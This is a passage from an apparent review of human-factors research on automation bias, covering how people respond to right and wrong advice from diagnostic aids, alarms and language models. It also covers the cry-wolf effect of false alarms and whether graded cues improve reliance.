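Skitka's second experiment tested whether warnings would cure automation bias, as they should if people simply didn't know that aids fail. In it, 144 students flew a similar simulation, alone or in pairs. All were told that the aid was imperfect. Some were also told that they *must* verify its instructions, and others were told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

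The order to verify, the word on the screen and a second crew member each made no detectable difference. Students taught about the two errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but the teaching did not reduce omission errors. Perhaps a warning is easier to apply when the aid gives an instruction to check than when it is silent and nothing reminds the operator to look.

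Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants manage the simulated plant described in the last section, with an aid that diagnosed faults. Everyone knew that the aid could be wrong, but only some experienced wrong diagnoses during training. That experience led them to inspect more of the readings they needed to verify each later diagnosis, though they still left some checks incomplete. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the main experiment, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. Too few people followed it to show whether the training had made commission errors rarer.

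*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results fit that conclusion only if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some training clearly reduces the bias. The wording of instructions may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 175 students classified tissue samples for an imaginary disease. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no figure. Warning students about the risk of error reduced how much of the AI's bias they took on.

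### How much harm should wrong advice do?

People who do worse when an aid is wrong are not necessarily over-relying on it, though experimenters often conclude that they are. Even the ideal operator in the second section accepted most of a good aid's errors. The table splits that worked example (an operator with a d' of 2 and an aid with a d' of 3) by whether the aid is right.

| How the operator uses the aid | Correct when the aid is right | Correct when the aid is wrong | Mistakes per 1,000 items |
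|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 84% | 84% | 159 |
| Moves the criterion half as far as ideal | 95% | 63% | 70 |
| Moves the criterion the ideal distance | 99% | 37% | 51 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 0% | 67 |

The ideal operator's accuracy falls by more than 60 percentage points when the aid is wrong. The accuracy of an operator who gives the aid too little weight still falls by 32 points. Someone who saw only that 32-point drop might conclude that this operator relies on the aid too much and recommend more scepticism, when the operator should give the aid more weight.

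A study therefore needs to measure how the same people, or similar ones, perform on the same cases without the aid. It also needs to compare the gains from right advice with the losses from wrong advice, in the proportions that occur in practice. In the example, wrong advice adds about 31 mistakes per 1,000 items for the ideal operator, and right advice prevents about 139.

Another problem is that planted errors make the aid less accurate than people have reason to expect. Suppose the ideal operator has learned to use the 93% accurate aid, and an experimenter secretly makes it wrong half the time. The operator would then be right on only 68% of items, compared with 84% alone, even though this way of using the aid would still be best outside the experiment.

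It is safer to infer over-reliance when the raw data can show conclusively whether the aid is right. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, so uncertainty could not justify following an instruction that a gauge contradicted. Their only possible excuse was the time and effort of checking the gauges. Medical images and case histories are seldom that conclusive.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

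The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with AI tools, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. Most of the recent experiments with professionals come from medicine.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran one of the most widely cited studies, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they were shown a rating they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below gives the estimated accuracy over those 40, assuming the rates in the other columns apply to them.

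| Radiologists | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Estimated accuracy over 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Copying every suggestion would have given the right answer in 70% of the 40 cases. The inexperienced radiologists did worse. They were wrong in about a fifth of the cases where the advice was right and in most of the cases where it was wrong, so they had trouble telling good advice from bad, and general scepticism would not have fixed that. Experience roughly doubled accuracy under wrong advice, but the comparison lacks unaided readings of the same 12 cases, so some of the advantage may simply reflect experienced radiologists' greater skill at reading mammograms.

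*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, tested written cases instead of images. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six cases each. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and got the leading diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 84.9% and 90.5% for the group with unaltered advice. If the planted errors account for the whole difference in reasoning scores, they lowered scores on the three altered cases by an average of about 23 points.

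The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists its aim as measuring the extent and patterns of automation bias. But every physician had AI advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong answers with the lost benefit of right ones. The flawed advice helped on balance if physicians working alone would have scored 70%, but did serious harm if they would have scored 85%. The trial still shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from bad advice.

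A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 physicians ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and three other language models' average rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings may have made them more careful, but they also provided a second opinion on which answers were wrong, and the trial cannot separate these effects.

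*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports a gap that is just as hard to interpret. Clinicians made the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. The same gap would appear if clinicians were right 42% of the time alone and the AI helped them a great deal, or if they were right 60% of the time alone and the AI mostly misled them. Clinicians also tended to be more confident with the AI switched on, but their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was correct.

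Studies that record people's answers before they see an aid's advice show the effect of that advice more clearly. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's decision and a heatmap of the areas behind it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was incorrect. At these rates, the feedback would improve overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 26% of the time. Students gained about as much as other participants from correct feedback but lost 9.6 points after incorrect feedback, which would raise their threshold to about 42%.

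*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working AI's own errors rather than planted ones. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Of the 560 aided answers, 38 had changed from right to wrong in line with the AI, and 29 from wrong to right.

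By that count the AI did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' average error shrank from about 14 percentage points to 12, because many estimates moved closer to the truth without crossing the threshold. Some of the 38 reversals may reflect ordinary inconsistency, since a pathologist who answers 24% one day can easily answer 27% two weeks later.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 reversals divided by all 560 answers, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The chance that an expert abandons a correct answer when the AI contradicts it must therefore be higher. Roy and colleagues, who tested AI agents rather than people, measured the equivalent chance directly by counting only cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

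More experienced pathologists moved less towards the AI's estimates. With a ten-second countdown, everyone moved further towards them. The share of reversals stayed at 7%, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points.

Experience thus seems to make people follow an AI less, but the mammography results suggest that the best readers can still lose the most. Both can be true because the loss depends on how readily someone defers and on how many of their judgments were correct to begin with. Following an AI less also doesn't always mean judging better, since the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave an AI's probabilities too little weight overall.

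For studies of thyroid diagnosis, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting helpful changes as well as harmful ones. A trial by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, shows why such records matter. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without an AI, four weeks apart. They were right 91.7% of the time with it and 83.2% without it. Their final diagnosis matched a wrong AI answer 93 times. Counting all 93 as automation bias could overstate the problem, because in 81 of them the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 were changes from right to wrong.

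Real errors tend to occur in cases that people also find hard, whereas an experimenter can plant an error in a case that almost anyone would get right alone. Planted errors may therefore overstate how often an AI overturns a correct judgment. They are less informative about the 81 cases, in which the AI failed to correct the pathologist's mistake and may have made the pathologist more confident in it.

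Even when a study shows that wrong advice reduces accuracy, the effect may not be specific to advice from machines. In an experiment described by Roy and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave clinicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate regardless of its label.

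## False alarms and misses: how each kind of error changes the operator

An aid's designer usually can't eliminate its errors but can move its threshold to choose which kind it makes more often. The table shows this tradeoff for an aid with a d' of 2 that examines 1,000 items, 100 of them signals.

| Threshold | Signals missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
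|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (c = +0.5) | 31 | 60 | 53% | 96.5% |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 16 | 143 | 37% | 97.9% |
| Low (c = −0.5) | 7 | 278 | 25% | 98.9% |

An operator's behaviour may change with the aid's errors, so a designer choosing between the high and low thresholds can't just weigh 24 extra misses against 218 extra false alarms. An operator who hears the low threshold's 278 false alarms may start to ignore alerts, including the 93 true ones. If the designer picks the high threshold, the aid misses 31 signals, and the operator may keep checking the raw data and neglect other work.

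### Compliance and reliance on silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished compliance from reliance. *Compliance* is a response to the aid's alerts, while *reliance*, in Meyer's narrow sense, is a response to the aid when it is silent or shows an all-clear. For example, a pilot who immediately stops other tasks when the engine alarm sounds is highly compliant, and one who never looks at the engine gauges while the alarm is quiet is highly reliant.

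An ideal operator would comply with alarms according to the aid's positive predictive value and rely on its silence according to its negative predictive value. This operator would comply fully with a smoke detector that misses half of all fires but never sounds without one, because the misses don't make its alarms less trustworthy. The operator would also rely completely on the silence of a detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast but never misses a fire. When a designer lowers an aid's threshold, an ideal operator therefore complies less and relies on silence more.

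Researchers call the loss of compliance after many false alarms the *cry-wolf effect*. Some loss of compliance is reasonable. In the table, an alert is right 53% of the time at the high threshold and 25% at the low one, so even an ideal operator would demand more evidence before acting on an alert at the low threshold. The effect is an error only if compliance falls further than the predictive value warrants. Several experiments have found that false alarms also make people trust the aid's *silence* less, which is harder to justify.

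### Two equally unreliable aids

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared an aid that made only false alarms with one that made only misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge. Two numbers above the gauge gave its proper value and the permitted deviation, such as 5,500 and 800. Both changed on every trial, so participants had to work out the limits and keep them in mind. The signal was a system failure, in which the needle went outside those limits.

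Each of the 80 scored trials lasted 30 seconds, and half of them contained a failure. Three of the four groups had an aid that announced failures in a synthesised voice. Participants knew whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it made. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, so its alerts were right 56% of the time and its silences were always right. The miss-prone aid announced only 8 failures and missed 32, so its alerts were always right and its silences were right 56% of the time.

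| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection d' | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure, all trials | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a true alert | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Tracking error before any failure or alert | 98 or 131 | 98 or 131 | 243 | 182 |

People with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as fast as people with the perfect aid, so its misses had not reduced their compliance. People with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond to true alerts. They were also significantly worse at detecting failures than people with no aid, but people with the miss-prone aid were not.

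The tracking error reveals reliance on silence. Dixon and colleagues measured it only from the start of each trial until a failure or an alert, when someone with the false-alarm-prone aid had no need to watch the gauge. An ideal participant would have given the joystick full attention and tracked as well as someone with the perfect aid. The actual participants tracked far worse, even on trials where no alert ever came. They seem to have been watching the gauge anyway. (The report gives the mean error as 131 with the perfect aid and 98 without an aid, yet describes the perfect aid as the better of the two, so the figures have probably changed places. Both are well below 243.)

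Participants with the miss-prone aid had good reason to watch the gauge, and their tracking also got worse. The difference between 182 and 243 was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that false alarms disrupted tracking more than misses did.

Participants may also have had a good reason to watch the gauge during silence. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so they could be fairly sure they would soon have to judge the gauge, and working out its limits in advance would save time. Dixon and colleagues doubted a similar explanation because these participants were slower to decide than the others, but the participants might have been even slower without the preparation.

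The fall in accuracy doesn't quite fit the fable either, because participants hesitated over the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts but then followed too many of the wrong ones. They reported a failure after 93% of true alerts and 35% of false ones. Dixon and colleagues take the 35% as a sign of low compliance, but it is high by the standard of an unbiased person with the unaided group's d' of 3.03, who would raise false alarms on only about 6.5% of trials.

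Neither imperfect aid improved detection, which is unsurprising because both were right on only 60% of trials and aids stop helping below roughly 70%. The difference between the two aids is more interesting because their overall accuracy was the same.

Eye movements show more directly what people do while an aid is silent. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for objects on the ground and watch four system gauges for failures. One aid made three false alarms and one miss during the ten failures, and another made three misses and one false alarm.

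| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Seconds until the first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 | 4.5 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots with the miss-prone aid complied fully with its alerts, looking at the gauges within about four seconds. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look and then about seven more to confirm that the alert was true. Each failure lasted only 30 seconds, so this delay could easily make them miss a real failure. The delay was also out of proportion to the number of false alarms, since nine of the aid's 12 alerts were correct if it announced the other nine failures.

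The false-alarm-prone aid freed hardly any attention for other work. Pilots who used it spent nearly as much time on the gauges as pilots with no aid, although it missed only one failure. But they attended to the search window about as much as pilots with the perfect aid, so they still relied on the aid's silence to some extent. Pilots with the miss-prone aid watched the gauges more than any other group, yet when they were busy they detected fewer failures than pilots with no aid.

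### Varying one predictive value at a time

Each biased aid in Dixon and colleagues' experiment made only one kind of error, which is unusual outside a laboratory. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used aids that made both kinds of error and varied one predictive value while holding the other at 90%.

Sixty students looked at blurred images of nine digits for two seconds each and decided whether a 3, the signal, was among them. Half the images contained a 3. Before each aided image, participants saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". For two groups, the red cue was right 90% of the time and the green cue either 75% or 95%. For the other two, the green cue was right 90% of the time and the red cue either 75% or 95%. After every trial, a message showed whether the participant's answer was right, and participants lost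 ten points for either kind of mistake.

Participants also judged some images without an aid, which gave each of them a personal baseline. The researchers could then measure how far each cue moved the criterion:

compliance = c<sub>no aid</sub> − c<sub>red</sub>

reliance on the green cue = c<sub>green</sub> − c<sub>no aid</sub>

A value of zero means that the cue made no difference.

Compliance with the red cue was about the same whether the green cue was right 75% or 95% of the time, as it should be. Reliance on the green cue, however, depended on how accurate the red cue was. Two groups had equally good green cues, but participants used the green cue when the red cue was right 95% of the time and gave it no measurable weight when the red cue was right 75% of the time.

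That was a serious mistake. Without the aid, participants had a d' of roughly 1 to 1.4. By the formula given earlier for the best cutoff, an unbiased person in that range should raise the criterion by about 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations after a green cue that is right 90% of the time. The group with the worse red cue barely changed it.

With only 15 people per group, the experiment might have missed a modest effect of the green cue's accuracy on compliance. But *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reports the same pattern in response times as well as in criteria, though not in participants' ratings of their own confidence. A designer who only asked people how confident they felt would have missed the effect.

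### Why false alarms might make silence less believable

False alarms may do more damage because they are easier to notice. When an alarm sounds and the gauge is normal, the error is obvious, whereas an operator may never discover a miss. This could explain a good deal in ordinary workplaces, but it cannot easily explain the experiment with the digits, where a coloured cue appeared on every trial and feedback exposed both kinds of error. Wiczorek and colleagues leave open a subtler version, in which people pay more attention to trials with an alert and so remember the errors on those trials better.

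The number of interruptions also cannot explain the result with the digits, because red and green cues interrupted participants equally. It could explain the result of the gauge experiment, where one aid sounded 72 times and the other eight.

Trust helps explain how people respond to alerts, but a single level of trust that rises and falls with every error does not fit the data. If errors caused a general loss of trust, either kind would reduce both compliance with alerts and reliance on silence. False alarms fit this pattern, but misses do not. In the experiment with the digits, people still complied with the aid that had the poor green cue, although it was as inaccurate overall as the aid with the poor red cue. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, an experiment that varied risk as well as the aid's errors, trust accounted for the link between false alarms and compliance. The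 evidence favoured no such role for trust in the link between misses and reliance on silence.

The remaining possible explanation is fear of missing something. Acting on a false alert usually wastes some time, while trusting the aid's silence when it has missed a signal can be disastrous, so people may stop relying on silence as soon as they have any reason to doubt the aid. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance on silence, but compliance fell only after a larger drop in the positive predictive value.

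Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested this explanation with 72 students, who saw the digits for one second and could then answer immediately or give up two points to look for another three seconds. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. Some participants believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and others believed they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

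The false-alarm-prone aid was right for 60% of its "target" cues and 80% of its "no target" cues. People who thought they were screening for cancer often took a second look after both kinds of cue. People who thought they were sorting tissue took far fewer second looks with the same aid. This supports the explanation that people looked again because they feared misses, since the aid's errors were identical and only the apparent stakes differed.

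With an aid whose two cues were both right 80% of the time, people took more second looks after "no target" than after "target". Wiczorek and Meyer interpret this as caution about misses, but it also happened among people whose task was presented as just sorting tissue, for whom neither answer should have been more dangerous. They suggest that looking for a 3 still felt like looking for a target. A simpler explanation may be that someone who spots a 3 in the first second can stop looking, while someone who hasn't spotted one can't be sure it isn't there. The extra checking would then reflect the difficulty of confirming an absence rather than any attitude to the aid.

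Fear of misses still accounts for more of the results than the other explanations do, particularly the effect of the cancer story. If it is the right explanation, the asymmetry would be strongest in the kind of work for which people buy alarms.

### Experiments in which false alarms did no extra harm

The asymmetry does not always appear. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) tried to reproduce it and test one explanation, that people side with an aid whose bias matches their own. Participants screened simulated baggage alone or with an aid prone to either misses or false alarms. A points system encouraged them to be liberal, conservative or neutral in their own judgments.

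People reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, whatever their own bias, as one would expect if its alerts were more believable. But neither speed nor accuracy showed that false alarms did more harm than misses in general. Bartlett, whose thesis includes the experiment, concludes that this difference may be less robust than earlier evidence suggested.

The aid in this experiment was right 95% of the time, which may matter a lot. If half the bags held a target and every error was a false alarm, its alerts would still be right 91% of the time. In the gauge experiment, alerts were right 56% of the time. The students looking for a 3 relied fully on the green cue when the red cue was right 95% of the time, but not at all when the red cue was right 75% of the time. All three results would make sense if false alarms undermine trust in an aid's silence only once they make up a substantial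 share of its alerts. A proper test would have to vary that share in several steps with the same task.

In another pair of experiments, pilots performed better with an alert that gave more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots keep a cursor on target while using a display and an alert to find aircraft on a collision course. The basic version of the alert was 75% accurate across 80 aircraft for two groups of 12 pilots, but it made ten misses and ten false alarms for one group and four misses and 16 false alarms for the other.

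The pilots whose aid had the lower threshold were better at both tasks. Averaged across the versions of the alert, their d' for conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the other pilots, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. An aid that rarely misses a conflict leaves pilots less reason to watch the traffic, which would explain the better tracking. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large gain in detection. Some of the difference may also be between the groups, since the two thresholds were tested on different pilots in separate experiments.

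By the counts above, lowering the threshold reduced the share of alerts that were right from 78% to 72% and raised the share of silences that were right from 71% to 82%. Wickens and Colcombe recommend a low threshold but warn against applying their result to systems in which most alerts are false. They also cite an analysis by Sorkin and Woods in which a person and an alarm together outperform the person alone only if the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low.

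### Crying wolf at work

Real alarms are often much less accurate than the ones in these experiments. At checkpoints where screeners judge an explosives detector's alarms themselves, the detector draws red frames around suspicious areas, and most frames surround harmless items. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) describes how the professional screeners tested by Hügli and colleagues responded to three simulated detectors.

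| Detector's hit rate | Detector's false alarm rate | Share of alarms that were right | Share of alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Falling compliance in this table is not by itself evidence of a mistake. The close match between the last two columns could reflect the cry-wolf effect, but a perfect screener, who followed every true alarm and dismissed every false one, would produce the same match.

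The alarms that screeners dismissed suggest they made a mistake. With the 86% detector, they ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. A second look at the image helps little with these, so the screener has to rely on the 30% chance that the alarm is right. At those odds, searching the bag is the better choice if missing an explosive is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless search, which is surely true at an airport.

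The screeners followed true alarms more often than false ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random. Their scepticism let explosives through, but it also led them to clear most of the 86% detector's many false alarms. As a result, they sent about as many harmless bags for a search as screeners with the other detectors did.

Air traffic controllers seem to cope better with false alerts. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 495 alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths in live traffic. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that these were true alerts, or that responses were slower. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*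 (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on the same work, adds that aircraft did not come too close to each other more often at those centres.

A likely reason is that the controllers did not need the alert. They often changed an aircraft's course before it sounded, which means they were watching the traffic themselves. A screener who cannot tell an explosive from cheese lacks that independent knowledge. The controllers' skill also had limits, since they complied less with alerts and relied more on the absence of one when a conflict was hard to picture.

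The study covered only five centres, and at least four in ten alerts were true at each. It cannot show what happens when almost every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes such a system in West African airspace, where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false, a rate at which a controller could work for months without hearing a true one.

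*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, cites a survey in which 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) collected 396,011 patient-monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical alarms, such as those for a loose electrode. In the two busier departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average.

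Staff confirmed the most serious alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less serious ones after 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour, which would roughly double the load in the busier departments, was associated with a further delay of one second for the most serious alarms and about 27 seconds for the others. Staff appear to have prioritized the most serious alarms. However, Johansson and colleagues could not tell true alarms from false ones, so they could not measure whether false alarms caused the delays. Hours with more alarms also have more patients, which leaves staff less time for any alarm.

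### What each threshold does to complacency

An aid with a high threshold misses more failures, which gives operators a reason to keep checking. In the gauge experiment, participants with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed, so they showed little complacency. But their vigilance made their tracking worse, and they reported failures on 18% of the trials where nothing was wrong. The student drone pilots also checked more with a miss-prone aid, but still overlooked many failures when they were busy.

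An aid with a low alarm threshold misses fewer signals, so operators can reasonably check less when it is silent. But they may check too little and overlook the rare signal the aid misses. False alarms may partly prevent this by keeping operators suspicious, as they apparently did among the drone pilots. That suspicion is hardly a benefit if the extra checks interrupt other work and rarely find anything.

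Frequent checking can be a justified response to an unreliable aid. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave students aids that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Those with the 70% aid felt compelled to inspect every image it had labelled "safe", and they were right to, because those images contained about nine of every 30 forbidden items. With a simple binary alarm, their d' was about 70% higher than the aid's. However, each group had only six people, and Zhou excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, which makes people's contribution look better than it was.

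The aid from the start of this discussion shows how complacency and the cry-wolf effect can have opposing effects. Suppose that frequent misses keep operators alert at the high threshold, so they catch 70% of the 31 signals that the aid misses. At the low threshold, the aid misses only seven signals, but the operators become complacent and catch just 20% of them. If they act on every true alert, they overlook about nine signals at the high threshold and about five at the low one, so the low threshold is safer despite their complacency.

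Most signals now reach the operator as alerts, so that advantage disappears if false alarms lead people to dismiss just four of the 93 true ones. If they dismissed half, as the screeners did with bare explosives, the number of overlooked signals would rise from five to about 52. A designer who lowers the threshold should therefore worry at least as much about whether people still act on alerts as about whether they still check when there is no alert.

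When fewer than half of the alarms are right, CASRA recommends searching every bag with an alarm instead of letting the screener decide. That prevents screeners from dismissing true alarms, but someone has to search the bags. Airports could probably manage this without extra staff if the detector flagged 5% of bags, but not if it flagged 20%. Screeners would still have to inspect the images for guns, knives and the bombs that the detector missed. A screener who has come to rely on the absence of an alarm may not look closely enough to find those bombs.

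## Cue format: whether presentation changes dependence

An explosives detector draws the same red frame whether the evidence is far above its alarm threshold or barely over it. If the frame also showed how strong the evidence was, a screener could follow the strong alarms and look harder at the weak ones. Changing a display is usually cheaper than building a better detector, so researchers have tried many ways of presenting an aid's output.

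In theory, a more informative cue offers a large gain. In Bartlett and McCarley's speckled-image task, the strength of the aid's evidence is how far its evidence value is from zero, and the aid makes most of its mistakes when that value is close to zero.

| Strength of the aid's evidence | Images per 1,000 | Aid's mistakes | Aid's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 136 | 44 | 68% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 166 | 17 | 90% |
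| 1 to 2 | 389 | 6 | 98% |
| Above 2 | 309 | fewer than 1 | 99.9% |

A yes-or-no cue hides these differences. With a graded cue, which also shows the strength, an operator who is right 84% of the time could follow the aid when the strength is at least 0.5 and ignore it otherwise. Even this crude rule would leave about 44 mistakes per 1,000 images, compared with 51 for perfect use of the yes-or-no cue.

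### Numbers, odds and words

Bartlett and McCarley suggested a rule of this kind, but their participants do not seem to have used one. The aid raised d' by 0.48 when it displayed messages such as "Orange 2.14", where a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, and by 0.55 when it named only the colour.

The difference of 0.07 is too small to show that the numbers did harm. Its 95% interval runs from 0.27 in favour of the graded cue to 0.41 in favour of the yes-or-no cue. If the people who saw the numbers had used them ideally, their d' would have been 0.31 higher than with ideal use of the colours alone. The data therefore suggest that people did not get the full benefit of the numbers, but a modest benefit remains possible.

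A value such as "2.14" may mean little to someone who doesn't know the scale. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested other formats in three further experiments with speckled images and a 93% accurate aid. The aid always named a colour. In the first two experiments, it also gave the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In the third, it expressed its confidence in words, either alone or with a visual display that showed it spatially.

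Some of these formats take more work to interpret than others. For the aid in the table, the likelihood ratio is e raised to three times the raw value. A raw value of 0.2 therefore means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or 65% confidence, and a raw value of 1 means odds of 20 to 1, or 95%. An operator who reads "65%" can see, without knowing anything about bell curves, that their own judgment may be more reliable if it is right 84% of the time.

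People did about equally well with every format. The aid helped, but aided sensitivity stayed well below the optimum and matched the predictions of some of the least efficient strategies. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that changing the format is unlikely to dramatically improve how people use a signal detection aid. If an obscure scale had been the main obstacle, people should have done better with confidence ratings or plain words.

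The difficulty of finding the right weights does not explain much either, since equal weights would have been nearly as good as ideal ones. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants were saving effort, because reading and remembering a number on every trial takes work and the colour already supplies an answer. The procedure may have added to that effort, because the aid's message vanished before the image appeared and participants had to remember the number while they judged the colours. Displaying the number beside the image would have removed the need to remember it.

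### Alarms with more than two levels

Graded cues have a better record in research on alarms. A *likelihood alarm* has at least two thresholds, so that weak evidence produces a warning and strong evidence a full alarm. In *Likelihood alarm displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested one with four levels, from silence to an urgent alert. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring four numbers to decide whether they came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and need not increase attentional load. But they tested only four people, and Wickens and Colcombe note that the graded alarm improved monitoring only when the tracking was difficult and never improved the tracking itself.

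In a study with no second task, St. John and Manes (2002) found that people searched more accurately when an aid ranked possible target locations on a five-level scale than when it gave a yes-or-no cue. People can use a ranking to decide where to look first, which is a simpler use of graded evidence than combining it with their own impression of an image.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) provide the clearest case for likelihood alarms. Sixty people ran a simulated chemical plant, where they solved subtractions to order chemicals and decided whether containers of the finished product needed repair, with a faulty container as the signal. One alarm system showed only green or red. The other used the same threshold for alerting but split its alerts into amber warnings and red alarms. Of every 100 containers, it gave 52 a warning and 16 an alarm, and 14 of the 16 alarms were correct.

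Among the half of participants who could not inspect the containers, those with the two-colour alarm ordered repairs after about two thirds of its alerts. Those with the three-colour alarm ordered repairs after 99% of the red alarms but only 31% of the amber warnings, and they made fewer wrong decisions.

The other participants could click to see the raw data, a picture whose marks they could count to be certain about the container. People with the two-colour alarm checked 92% of its alerts. People with the three-colour alarm checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms, and acted on the rest without checking. Both groups were equally accurate about the containers, but the three-colour group completed more orders. The benefit of the three-colour alarm was now in the other task, so an experiment that measured only detection would have missed it.

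The pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments also had two tasks, but a third alert level did not help them. The yes-or-no version of their alert announced a conflict by voice or turned the border of the traffic display red. The three-level version added a milder spoken warning or an amber border. In the first experiment, the third level did not change how accurately pilots detected conflicts, and it raised their tracking error by about 7%. In the second, it made detection worse when the tracking was difficult, although Sorkin and colleagues found a benefit in that condition. Colcombe's dissertation, which covers four experiments with the same kind of display, also reports that graded alerts did not offset the drawbacks of a lower alert threshold.

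Workload alone therefore cannot explain why graded alarms help in some experiments and not in others. A better explanation may be how informative the alarm levels were. The table shows how often each kind of alert was right. The chemical plant figures come from a later experiment with nearly the same alarms.

| | All alerts, yes-or-no version | Top level, graded version | Middle level, graded version |
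|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 43% | 88% | 29% |
| Pilots, first experiment | 78% | 81% | 48% |
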